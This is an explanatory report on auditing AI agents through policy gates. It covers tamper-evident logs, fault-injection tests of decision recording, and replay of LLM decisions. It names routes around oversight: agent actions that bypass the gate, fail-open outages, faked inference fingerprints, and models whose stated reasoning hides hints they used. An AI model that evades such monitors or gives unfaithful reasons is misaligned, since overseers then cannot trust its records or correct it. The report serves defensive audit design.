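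Zhao illustrates that warning with CatchBench, a benchmark from Zhao's own group with 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on OWASP guidance scored 0.654 overall, on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' scores by source ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. If a firm quoted only the overall score, a buyer would have little idea how the rules would perform on the buyer's own agents.

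### A record for one email

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a fuller design. One decision point evaluates each action, and separate controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out its decision. The record contains the full chain of delegation, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each control on whether it carried out its part of the decision, identifiers that link related records, and a cryptographic seal. The controls' reports matter because a gate's decision may have no effect, as with the refunds in Kanno's test.

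The table shows what such a record for tx-19 would contain if the firm had taken Zhao's advice and made the gateway check for grants. The account, grant, hash and times come from Zhao's case, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | Entry for tx-19 | Writer | Consequence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | tx-19 | Agent, repeated by the server and gateway | Auditors struggle to match the logs, as with tx-31 |
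| Chain of authority | Alvarez, then doc-agent 2.4.1, with permissions and expiry times | Authorisation server | The agent appears to have acted alone |
| Action and arguments | Email to counsel@example.org, attachment hash 9f2c…e1 | Agent, and separately the gateway | Compliance with P-7 is undecidable |
| Approval | Grant g-5531, Alvarez, 10:02:11, same recipient and hash | Authorisation server | Only the agent's word remains |
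| Rule and version | P-7, version 3, clause on grants | Gateway | An auditor may apply a later version |
| Other facts the rule used | None | Gateway | Replay may give a different answer |
| Decision | Allow | Gateway | Refused attempts disappear from view |
| Effect | Delivered at 10:02:15 | Gateway | The decision may not have taken effect |
| Protection | Signature, hash of the previous entry, outside checkpoint | Each writer, and an outside party | Later edits may go unnoticed |

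Tallam's definition of the record does not include the other facts a rule used. In that design, a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, a rule may bar an agent that has read confidential files from emailing outsiders. Tallam argues that the same inputs, including the session's history, always produce the same decision. Replaying a decision therefore requires that history, so the record should either contain it or point to the entries needed to rebuild it.

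Identifiers link each record to related ones, which also helps an auditor distinguish a lost record from an action that never happened. Tallam tested a reconstruction method on a thousand synthetic workflows with some records withheld. The method never ruled out an action that had taken place, and extra records never made its conclusions vaguer. It is useful for limiting the possible damage after an incident, but the test does not cover an agent that acts outside the architecture.

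If the gateway can block emails as well as log them, its log is still independent of the agent, but the gateway is now recording its own decisions. To check the gateway, an auditor needs another source, such as the recipient's mail server.

### Records from before the decision

Even a perfect entry for tx-23 would not explain why an agent with only one outside correspondent was able to email anybody. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that accountability requires records of the whole process around a decision. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts treat a public decision as a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. Their version, which they call reviewability, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Organisations would keep suitable records at each stage, from commissioning and design through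 testing and individual decisions to later investigations.

For the document agent, these records would show who decided not to limit its recipients, who approved version 3 of P-7 and why it allows batches, and what the firm did after the press email. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead by pointing to the wrong part of the process. From the email logs alone, tx-23 looks like a mistake by Alvarez or the agent, but the design records might show that a manager had rejected a limit on recipients as inconvenient.

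Traceability, the subject of *Outlining Traceability* (2021), is a closely related principle. It requires evidence of how a system worked and of how and why its makers built it, and it connects that evidence to the goals of governance. If P-7 is meant to keep confidential documents inside the firm, an auditor who knows this can ask whether it does.

A firm need not record everything. Cobbe and colleagues point out that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process opaque, whether the organisation intends this or hasn't thought about its readers. Recording everything also creates privacy risks. Zhao would limit the independent record to the fields the decision rule needs. A hash suits that aim because it lets an auditor confirm that Alvarez approved the same file the gateway delivered, without the log containing the document. The auditor would still need a copy of the file to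 see what the press received.

### How practical such records are

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. In one, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. The scanner reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds of the 617 involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The scan did not examine audit logs. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a reason not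 to treat all 617 reported problems as confirmed defects.

Their evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, their runtime gate, intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. These figures cover the automated check, and a call that needs human approval must also wait for the person to respond.

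Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers picked the attacks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

The remaining experiment tested what an auditor can recover without logs. As several agents write a text together, the method slightly biases each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, against at most 4% for the comparison methods. The method works only if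 the firm sets it up in advance. It might show which agent drafted the email to the press, but not whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of one working system on all five dimensions.

### What no record settles

A grant shows that someone signed in as Alvarez and approved a recipient and a hash, but not whether Alvarez opened the attachment or understood who would receive it. More detailed logs, such as a record of how long the document stayed on screen, can narrow the possibilities, but a person can look at a page for two minutes without taking it in. Zhao argues for approving limited batches because asking for a click on every email may encourage people to accept whatever the machine proposes. The logs in this example cannot settle whether approvers read what they approve, which has to be studied through experiments and case files. A verdict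 on P-7 also does not determine who is legally responsible for the email.

Even a complete record may not settle whether an agent broke a rule that depends on what a text means. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval, because a machine can check these from recorded fields. Their example of a rule outside the framework is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. If the firm kept the full text of every email, people could still disagree about whether a job title and the name of a small town identify somebody. The firm could instead adopt a structural rule that bans copying anything from the customer database into an email. An auditor could check that rule if the log tracked where each piece of text came from, but it would forbid many harmless messages and would not catch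 an agent that described a customer in its own words.

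## A policy gate for AI agents under failure: is every decision recorded?

In the email case, the auditor could not judge one email because the firm had lost an hour of the authorisation server's log. Logs get lost when databases crash, disks fill up or networks fail. A gate depends on all three, so its records are most at risk when something else has already gone wrong. Its engineers have to make sure that nobody can change old entries unnoticed, a problem cryptographers have worked on since at least the 1990s. They also have to make sure that every decision gets an entry. In November 2026, Shaw tested a solution to this second problem by making a gate's supporting systems fail in various ways and counting the missing records.

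### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash chain makes each entry's fingerprint depend on the one before it. In Shaw's system, the rule is:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, written in a fixed format so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀, and the entries carry consecutive numbers.

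The table shows a chain of three refund decisions. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of 120 dollars, allow | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Refund of 900 dollars, deny | 7a1c | e45b |
| 3 | Refund of 450 dollars, allow | e45b | 30d9 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 from "deny" to "allow". An auditor who recalculates its hash gets b812, say, instead of e45b. Replacing the stored hash doesn't hide the change, because entry 3's hash was calculated from e45b and no longer matches. The person would have to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. Someone with full control of the log could do that, since the formula contains no secret. The chain therefore protects against such a person only if an outsider has kept a copy of the latest hash, called the head. An outsider who noted 30d9 last week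 would see that the rewritten chain ends in a different value.

The refund record in Shaw's earlier example could disappear unnoticed because the chain still verifies without entry 3. Entries 1 and 2 have consecutive numbers and correct hashes, just as they did before the third refund. Each entry refers only to earlier ones, so entry 2 contains no sign that another followed. Removing entry 2 instead would leave a gap in the numbers and a hash that matches no remaining entry. Cryptographers call the deliberate deletion of the newest entries a truncation attack.

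### Merkle trees and copies held outside

Shaw traces hash-chained audit logs back to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. A plain chain is slow to check because an auditor confirming one refund among a million has to recalculate long stretches of it. Merkle trees make this faster. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a refund belongs to the tree, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, which means three hashes for a log of eight entries and 20 for a log of a million.

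Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied such trees to logs in 2009. Their design also gives short proofs that a later version of a log extends an earlier one without changing it. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 specification for public logs of website certificates, added signed roots, and Shaw's system follows that design. At intervals, the system signs the root of a tree that covers a range of entries, and this signed root is called a checkpoint.

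A checkpoint is most useful once it is outside the operator's control. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a witness, an identified outside party that adds its signature to a particular checkpoint. If entries under that checkpoint later disappear, the remaining log no longer matches it. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that without a witness, an operator could sign two versions of the log and show them to different readers.

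Checkpoints also leave the newest entries exposed. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred entries at a time did not yet have a checkpoint.

In Certificate Transparency, a log issues a signed promise to add a certificate within a set time, and auditors later check whether it did. A shop's refund gate could likewise issue a signed promise to record each decision later, but if the gate crashed before recording a decision, the refund would already have been paid.

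### Recording before answering

The gate that Shaw tested, Oathpost, takes the stricter approach of saving the record before it answers. When an agent's software asks whether a refund may go ahead, the decision point works through seven steps:

1. It checks that it and its policy engine have the same version of the rules.
2. It reads running counts, such as the number of recent calls, from a fast in-memory store.
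3. It looks up the tool in a registry.
4. It evaluates the rules in two separate engines, which must agree.
5. It checks permissions, approvals, budgets and emergency stop switches.
6. It adds the decision to the hash chain and commits it to the database.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

Committing means making a change permanent. With its normal settings, the PostgreSQL database writes the change to a recovery log on disk before reporting success, so the change survives a crash. Oathpost creates its answer only after that report arrives. If a step fails, the agent's software normally gets a "service unavailable" error instead of a decision.

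For decades, databases have committed a change before acknowledging it, and other prototypes already apply the idea to agents. Shaw's contribution was to measure whether the records stay complete when the gate's supporting systems fail. The study defines completeness by five properties.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If a client received a decision, the chain holds that decision exactly once, under the right request and with the same outcome |
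| Single record | No request has more than one decision record |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent |
| Chain intact | The numbers run without gaps and every hash is correct |
| Fail mode honoured | A call that needs permission runs only after a recorded "allow", and a call that may run during an outage leaves either a decision record or a note that it ran without one |

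Only the fourth property can be tested from the chain alone. For the first three, Shaw's test client gave each request a unique identifier and kept its own list of the answers it received. After each run, a checking program compared that list with the chain. The client's list served as an independent record, although the same person wrote both the gate and the checker.

### Thirteen faults and 155,946 requests

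Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second. Shaw introduced a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40, except in the runs that killed the decision point, which Shaw killed and restarted three times. The 13 faults were:

- the database stopped, killed or frozen
- the network to the database cut (and restored in two different ways) or slowed (by two different amounts)
- the storage for the records full
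- the decision point killed
- the policy engine killed or frozen
- the in-memory store killed or frozen

The experiment had 70 runs, five for each fault and five without any fault, with 155,946 requests in total. Clients received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 "unavailable" errors, and 1,668 requests got no answer. Every decision a client received was in the chain exactly once, every record matched a request, and all 70 chains passed verification. When the storage filled up, for example, the gate kept making decisions for a few seconds until no free space was left, then refused every request until Shaw freed some.

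Shaw rightly advises against using the zero failures in 125,112 trials to put the true failure rate below about 1 in 40,000, as a standard rule of thumb would. A record can get lost only in the fraction of a second around a fault, so most of those decisions were never at risk. The relevant sample is five attempts per fault (15 for killing the decision point), which could easily miss a rare loss. Shaw also stopped the database program but never cut the machine's power, and no request in these runs led to an enforced refusal.

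### Seven decisions that vanished

A checker might find no losses because it can't detect them. To rule this out, Shaw ran a kind of seeded test. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes it report success before the change has reached the disk. Its documentation warns against this setting when a client will act on the assumption that the database will keep the transaction, as an agent does after an "allow".

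Shaw switched on the weakened setting and killed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven. The gate had sent all seven answers between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. All five chains still passed verification. The same fault under the normal setting lost nothing in five runs. If the setting made no difference, the chance that the five runs with losses would be the five with the weakened setting is 1 in 252.

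An auditor who only verified the chains could not have told the weakened gate from the sound one. The two differed in a single database setting, so an auditor needs evidence of how the operator set it throughout the period, and preferably a client's own list of answers to compare with the chain. The seeded test shows that the checker can detect missing decisions, but Shaw planted no duplicate or phantom records to test the other checks.

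### Recorded decisions that nobody acted on

The faults did produce the opposite error, records of decisions that did not reach the client in time. Of the 1,668 requests without an answer, 287 had records in the chain. In some cases the decision point had failed after saving the record, and in others the client had stopped waiting. One more request received an "unavailable" error although the database had saved an "allow" for it, because the database crashed before confirming the commit.

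Late answers were much more common. The product's client library waits two seconds for a decision, and 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, took longer. Nearly half of these came from the runs where the in-memory store failed, because each attempt to read it had to time out first. By the time these answers arrived, real client software would already have refused the call or gone ahead without a decision.

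The chain therefore lists decisions, not executed actions. If the shop's gate fails closed, an entry may show an allowed refund of 450 dollars that the agent never made, and an auditor who adds up the allowed refunds will overstate what the shop paid. For most purposes this error is less serious than a payment without a record. Shaw argues that no gate can remove it entirely, because over an unreliable network a gate cannot record a decision and inform the client of it in a single step. The auditor has to compare the chain with the refund tool's own log or the payment processor's statement.

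Shaw proposes two untested improvements. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that the gate refuses instead of recording a decision too late to be useful. When the client stops waiting and goes ahead anyway, it could also link its own note to the decision it had been waiting for.

### Refusing or carrying on during an outage

When the gate cannot answer and fails closed, the client refuses the refund call. If the gate fails open, the call goes ahead, but in Oathpost the client first writes a gap marker to its local disk to record that the call ran without a decision.

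Shaw tested both choices through the real client library, with 17,810 calls in 20 runs. Half of the callers had a strict role, which enforced the rules and failed closed. The other half had a lenient role, which only observed violations and failed open. The table covers the 15 runs with an outage.

| System killed | Strict role: calls refused | Lenient role: calls that ran with only a gap marker |
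|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Decision point | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| In-memory store | 105 of 2,123 | 0 of 1,989 |

Every strict call that ran had a recorded "allow", and every lenient call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker. When the in-memory store failed, 65 lenient calls left both, because the client timed out while the gate was still working. Counting checked and unchecked calls separately would count those 65 twice.

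The strict role's 364 refusals happened because it fails closed. They were probably legitimate requests that failed because a server was down, since the gate allowed all 3,000 of the role's calls in the runs without a fault. Refusing a legitimate refund during an outage is usually acceptable. The customer can wait a few minutes, whereas a wrong payment may be hard to recover, and failing open would remove the spending limit during every outage.

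Failing open is easier to justify when the action is harmless or a delay would do damage. An agent that looks up opening hours should not stop because a log is unavailable. A gate that only observes would never block a call, so there is little reason for it to halt work when it can't keep records. In an IETF draft that Shaw cites, Liu and Ni say that such observers should generally fail open. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, follows the same principle, and its designers accept losing some events when its collector is unreachable.

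A firm can set the fail mode separately for each role, such as closed for refunds and open for lookups. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles that enforce the rules, although its documentation recommends closed for those roles. A shop that switched on its 500-dollar limit and changed nothing else would have a hard block while the gate was running but none while it was down, and Shaw's results for enforcing roles would not apply to it. An auditor should therefore ask for each role's fail mode and for the gap markers. The markers identify the unchecked calls but not what the gate would have decided about them, and Shaw did not test whether the markers survive a crash of the client that holds them.

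A gate can also fail in part. When the in-memory store was down, Oathpost kept making decisions for the lenient role but treated its running counts as zero, so a monthly limit on refunds per customer might never trigger. Oathpost marked the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed in 2,118 records, but an auditor who read only the outcome field would miss this.

### What the guarantee costs

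At 20 decisions a second, the server spent an average of 28.6 milliseconds on each decision, including 12.9 milliseconds (about 45%) saving the record. For one customer organisation, which Shaw calls a tenant, the server could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while returning 99% of answers within half a second. That rate varied from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions, and all the tests ran on one laptop that was also in ordinary use, so the median is only a rough guide. Sustained for a whole day, it would be about five million decisions, far more than most shops need, although a large company's agents could exceed the rate at busy times.

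The chain limits how quickly a tenant's decisions can be recorded, because each entry needs the hash of the one before and entries must be added one at a time. Each addition blocks the next for about 13 milliseconds, which allows at most roughly 77 entries a second. Tenants have separate chains and do not block each other. Four tenants together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

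Waiting for the disk accounted for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Messages between the gate and the database probably took another 4.5, and Shaw attributes most of the rest to preparing the entry. The unsafe setting that lost seven decisions therefore saved little time, and the sustained rate rose only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the noise. Delay in reaching the database had a much larger effect. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with it, the gate delivered about one decision a second. Shaw suggests combining the messages into one or letting several entries share a disk write, which should raise the limit without weakening the guarantee.

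Beshane measured a much simpler prototype on different hardware. It handled 27,193 requests a second when it did not wait for the disk, but only about 242 when it waited for each record to be written. The prototype does little besides write to a local file, so waiting for the disk took up most of the time. These results do not conflict with Shaw's, but they mean that a firm has to measure the slowdown on its own system.

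Beshane also gives a general reason to save the record durably before answering. If a system answers first, a crash can always fall between the answer and the record, and neither cryptography nor a background queue can close that gap. Beshane's prototype therefore returns each decision with a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk. A client who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, which would reveal a missing entry even if the chain verified. The prototype replaces an earlier asynchronous design. Beshane's released code did not reproduce the performance figures published for that earlier design.

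### Designs that answer first

Many systems answer first and save the record afterwards. Open Policy Agent, which Oathpost uses to evaluate its rules but not to keep its records, sends its decision logs to a remote server in batches. If the server reports an error, Open Policy Agent keeps the batch and tries again. According to Shaw, it holds the waiting entries in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out. Operators can also cap the number of entries per second, and the software discards any above the cap.

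An entry that arrives may still be incomplete. If the outside data a policy fetched makes an entry too large to send, Open Policy Agent removes that data and sends the rest. The entry still shows what was decided, but replaying the decision may no longer be possible.

The software can still be used for audits. Its maintainers designed the logs for debugging as well, and most debugging can tolerate a few missing entries. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a commercial version that holds waiting entries in memory by default, but lets operators hold them on disk or do without the waiting area. When logging is on, Open Policy Agent returns an identifier with each decision. A client could store these identifiers and later look for each one in the log, which is essentially Shaw's check for missing decisions.

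*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a production gateway between a company's applications and several vendors' language models. The gateway first sent its usage records through an in-memory queue. It lost records silently when the queue was full, when repeated attempts to send them failed, when a server shut down and when a client disconnected early. The engineers moved the records to the access log of Envoy, the proxy on which they had built the gateway. Envoy writes a line for every exchange, including rejected ones, and each line survives a gateway crash once it is on disk.

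The new log also had a fault. Envoy discards certain data unless its configuration explicitly allows them, so whole columns would have been empty. Only an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy revealed the problem, which a check that counted lines would have missed.

A "fail-closed" system may still write its log asynchronously. Shaw describes an authorisation layer for agents that refuses a call when it cannot decide, but writes its audit record only after it has answered. During an outage it still blocks calls, but the records of those decisions may be lost. A buyer has to ask separately what happens when the decision point fails and when the log fails.

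### What the competing drafts would require

The IETF may set up a working group on such records. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session in May to prepare for one, arguing that existing logs and permission systems each capture only part of an agent's activity. Shaw reports that the group had not formed by late November. Meanwhile, individuals have submitted competing, non-binding drafts that differ on when to write a record, what it should describe and who should keep it.

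The March version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specified a hash chain but not when to write an entry. In the August version, Sharif acknowledges that a log could have met every March requirement without being evidence that a check had stopped anything. The new version requires a refusal or an escalation to be recorded before the action would run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one record before every payment and another after it. These paired records would remove much of the ambiguity that Shaw found, because an "allow" without a second record would indicate that a refund may never have happened.

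Sharif also has agents document gaps after a crash and close each session with a hash of its entries and, preferably, a count of them. According to Shaw, a later revision adds signed statements of completeness. These measures can expose entries that disappear after the session closes. But the count comes from the same component that wrote the entries, so it cannot include an action that component missed. Sharif recommends that the component be independent of the agent in more demanding settings.

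*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes that gates record every decision instead of logging actions, because a log of actions omits refunds that the gate refused and permissions that nobody used. Under the draft, gates would sign refusals as carefully as approvals, and each record must disclose whether its writer can block the action. If the refund tool can be reached only through the gate, a recorded refusal means that no refund took place, but if the gate only advises, the refund may have gone ahead anyway, as in Kanno's test of the LOG_ONLY mode.

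Bradley B points out that agreement between any two logs doesn't prove that the decision came first. If the gate's log and the payment log agree on a refund of 450 dollars, somebody might still have approved the refund after paying it. The draft's main solution is for the gate to create an unpredictable code with each approval and for the refund tool to require that code. The tool cannot use a code that doesn't exist yet, so a refund whose record contains the code must have followed the decision, regardless of the timestamps. Each code should work only once and should expire, or an old approval could cover new refunds.

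The drafts on custody treat the operator as untrusted. Because operators can alter their own logs, *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) would place records with an independent custodian, who would check the sequence for missing entries. These records are made after the action, so they cannot serve as the record that must exist before the refund goes out. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) links each decision to a receipt for its execution.

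Who holds the signing key also matters. *Notarized Agents* (2026) reviews several receipt designs and finds that the operator's side often holds the key. In its own design, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt. For a refund, that could be the payment processor, which has its own reasons to keep accurate records. *CATP* (2026), which keeps the evidence on the operator's machine, acknowledges that its receipts cannot prove the machine is trustworthy or reveal logs the operator has not disclosed.

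### Actions that never reach the gate

Shaw assumes that every relevant call goes through the gate, so the experiment does not test coverage. Even the client's list would not show a refund that bypassed the gate, because the list contains only requests sent to the gate. To measure coverage, an auditor needs an independent record of what the agent did.

*guardscope* (2026) takes that record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and the network. The method first examines a gate's source code and predicts which of 15 routes for an agent's actions the gate can check. It then runs a fixed set of tasks on a working installation, compares the gate's decision records with the kernel's record, and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. The researchers tried the method on two agent programs with real products, including Microsoft's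 agent governance toolkit.

A vendor could use such a test to publish the routes its product inspects, which would be more informative than a general promise to monitor agents. The result would still depend on how the agent and its controls are arranged. *guardscope* distinguishes eight arrangements, and a customer whose arrangement differs from the vendor's would have to repeat the test. For a refund, the kernel's record can show that a program contacted the payment system, but if the message was encrypted, the auditor will need the payment processor's records to find out how much money moved.

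Engineers can also raise coverage by keeping the payment system's credentials only on the gate's side, or by making the refund tool require a fresh code from the gate. With either design, an agent has no approved way to pay a refund without asking the gate first. The auditor's question then narrows to whether anyone has issued other credentials that work.

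## A language model as the gate: re-running its decision and testing its stated reason

Once a gate records every decision, an auditor can replay any of them. A fixed rule should give the same answer again. If it doesn't, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the gate did not run the rule it logged.

A fixed rule cannot judge whether a customer's account of a broken lamp is believable, so suppose the shop adds a language model to the gate. The model reads the customer's message, the order history and the refund policy, then answers "allow" or "deny" and gives a reason. Re-running its decision takes a much longer record than re-running a fixed rule, and the answer may still change between runs. The auditor also has to decide how much to trust the stated reason.

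### What a replay needs

A language model writes text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher values, it draws at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed.

Anything the model read could have affected its answer, so the record has to include all of that text. Links are not enough, because a linked page may change. The software that runs the model can also affect its answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a way to prove sampled parts of a model's computation, requires a registry to fix the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the method of choosing tokens and the software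 version. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) adds the hardware and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

| Item | Refund gate's entry | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and number format of the weights | The vendor may have changed the model behind the same name |
| Full prompt | Instructions, customer's message, tokenizer version | A reworded instruction may change the answer |
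| Retrieved documents | Refund policy as it read that day | The replay uses today's policy |
| Tool outputs | Order history, support notes | The model judges a different customer history |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and seed | Chance alone may change the answer |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, type of GPU, how the GPUs share the work | Small rounding differences appear |
| Batch size | One number for each step | Rounding varies with how busy the server was |

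A shop that runs its own model can record all of this. A shop that rents one through a vendor's interface usually sees neither the hardware nor the batch size, and the vendor may add hidden instructions to the prompt. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that replay checks work for someone who has the weights, the full text the model read and the seed, and that the customer of a closed model never has all three. That shop's auditor must either rely on the vendor for an exact replay or run the gate many times and study how often it gives each answer.

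### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a large open model from the Qwen3 family received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

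The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token.

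The order of the additions varies because the software splits up a sum according to the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The same refund request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at noon and at midnight. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was the GPU, the processor that runs such models, because it does many additions at once and can combine them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that this almost never happens when a model generates text. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time.

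Most of these differences disappear in later rounding or are too small to change which token scores highest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the gate writes only "allow" or "deny", its decision may flip only when the case is close. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one changed word early on can change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, and traced differences in their answers to the batch size and the number and version of the GPUs.

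Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the affected calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the fix slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first fixed version and 42 seconds after some tuning, which is still about 60% longer. The researchers had put little effort into optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used serving program has since adopted the approach. According to Cankaya, the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, report that their own version adds minimal overhead.

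Cankaya's alternative leaves the software alone and records the batch size. In his experiments, repeated runs agreed to the last bit once he had fixed the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to integers, whose software did add numbers in whatever order they arrived. Only the number of neighbouring requests affected the result, never their content. An auditor can therefore replay one customer's refund without seeing what the others in the batch had asked. (If the server mixes requests at different stages of processing, the record also needs their lengths and stages.)

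Given these results, a failed replay is weak evidence that anyone altered the record if the record lacks the hardware, software or batch size, because the different answer may be due to rounding. If the record is complete and the software gives repeatable results, even a small mismatch means that something in the record is false.

### Checking which model answered

The shop's log may list a large, expensive model when the vendor used a cheaper one without telling the shop. Vendors commonly save money through quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The shop can't tell from a refund decision alone that the model was quantized.

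*DiFR* (2025) tests for this by giving a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and random seed. Fixing the seed leaves an honest vendor very little choice of tokens, so differences from the trusted copy's output add up as evidence. Within 300 output tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest output with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A gate that writes one word per decision would take hundreds of decisions to produce that many tokens. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens, but the vendor has to supply the fingerprints.

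*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model wrote it. An operator could type "allow" by hand, run the finished text through the model, save the resulting fingerprints in the log and pass the check. Comparing tokens under a fixed seed is harder to cheat, provided the operator could not choose a seed afterwards that produces the answer they want.

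Cankaya goes further and recomputes the model's internal values exactly. His software imitates several types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. For the most complicated part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared, without a single difference. This is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor rechecks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

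P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the shop's records are false, rechecking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 rechecks. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling is suited to catching a vendor that routinely cheats to save money, but it offers little protection against a manager who falsified one particular refund, because that record probably won't be in the sample.

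All of these checks establish which computation produced the word "deny". They leave open whether the reason next to it is accurate.

### The reason in the log

Suppose the gate denied a $450 refund and logged the reason "The photo does not clearly show damage". An auditor would take this as the cause of the denial. Researchers test such explanations by introducing an influence whose effect on the decision they can measure, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

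*CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, the paper calculates the share in which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to have reached the hinted answer by guessing.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran an influential experiment of this type at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used six kinds of hint, and the share of cases in which a model disclosed using one was often below 20%, according to the review in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more accurate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour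 but cannot rule it out.

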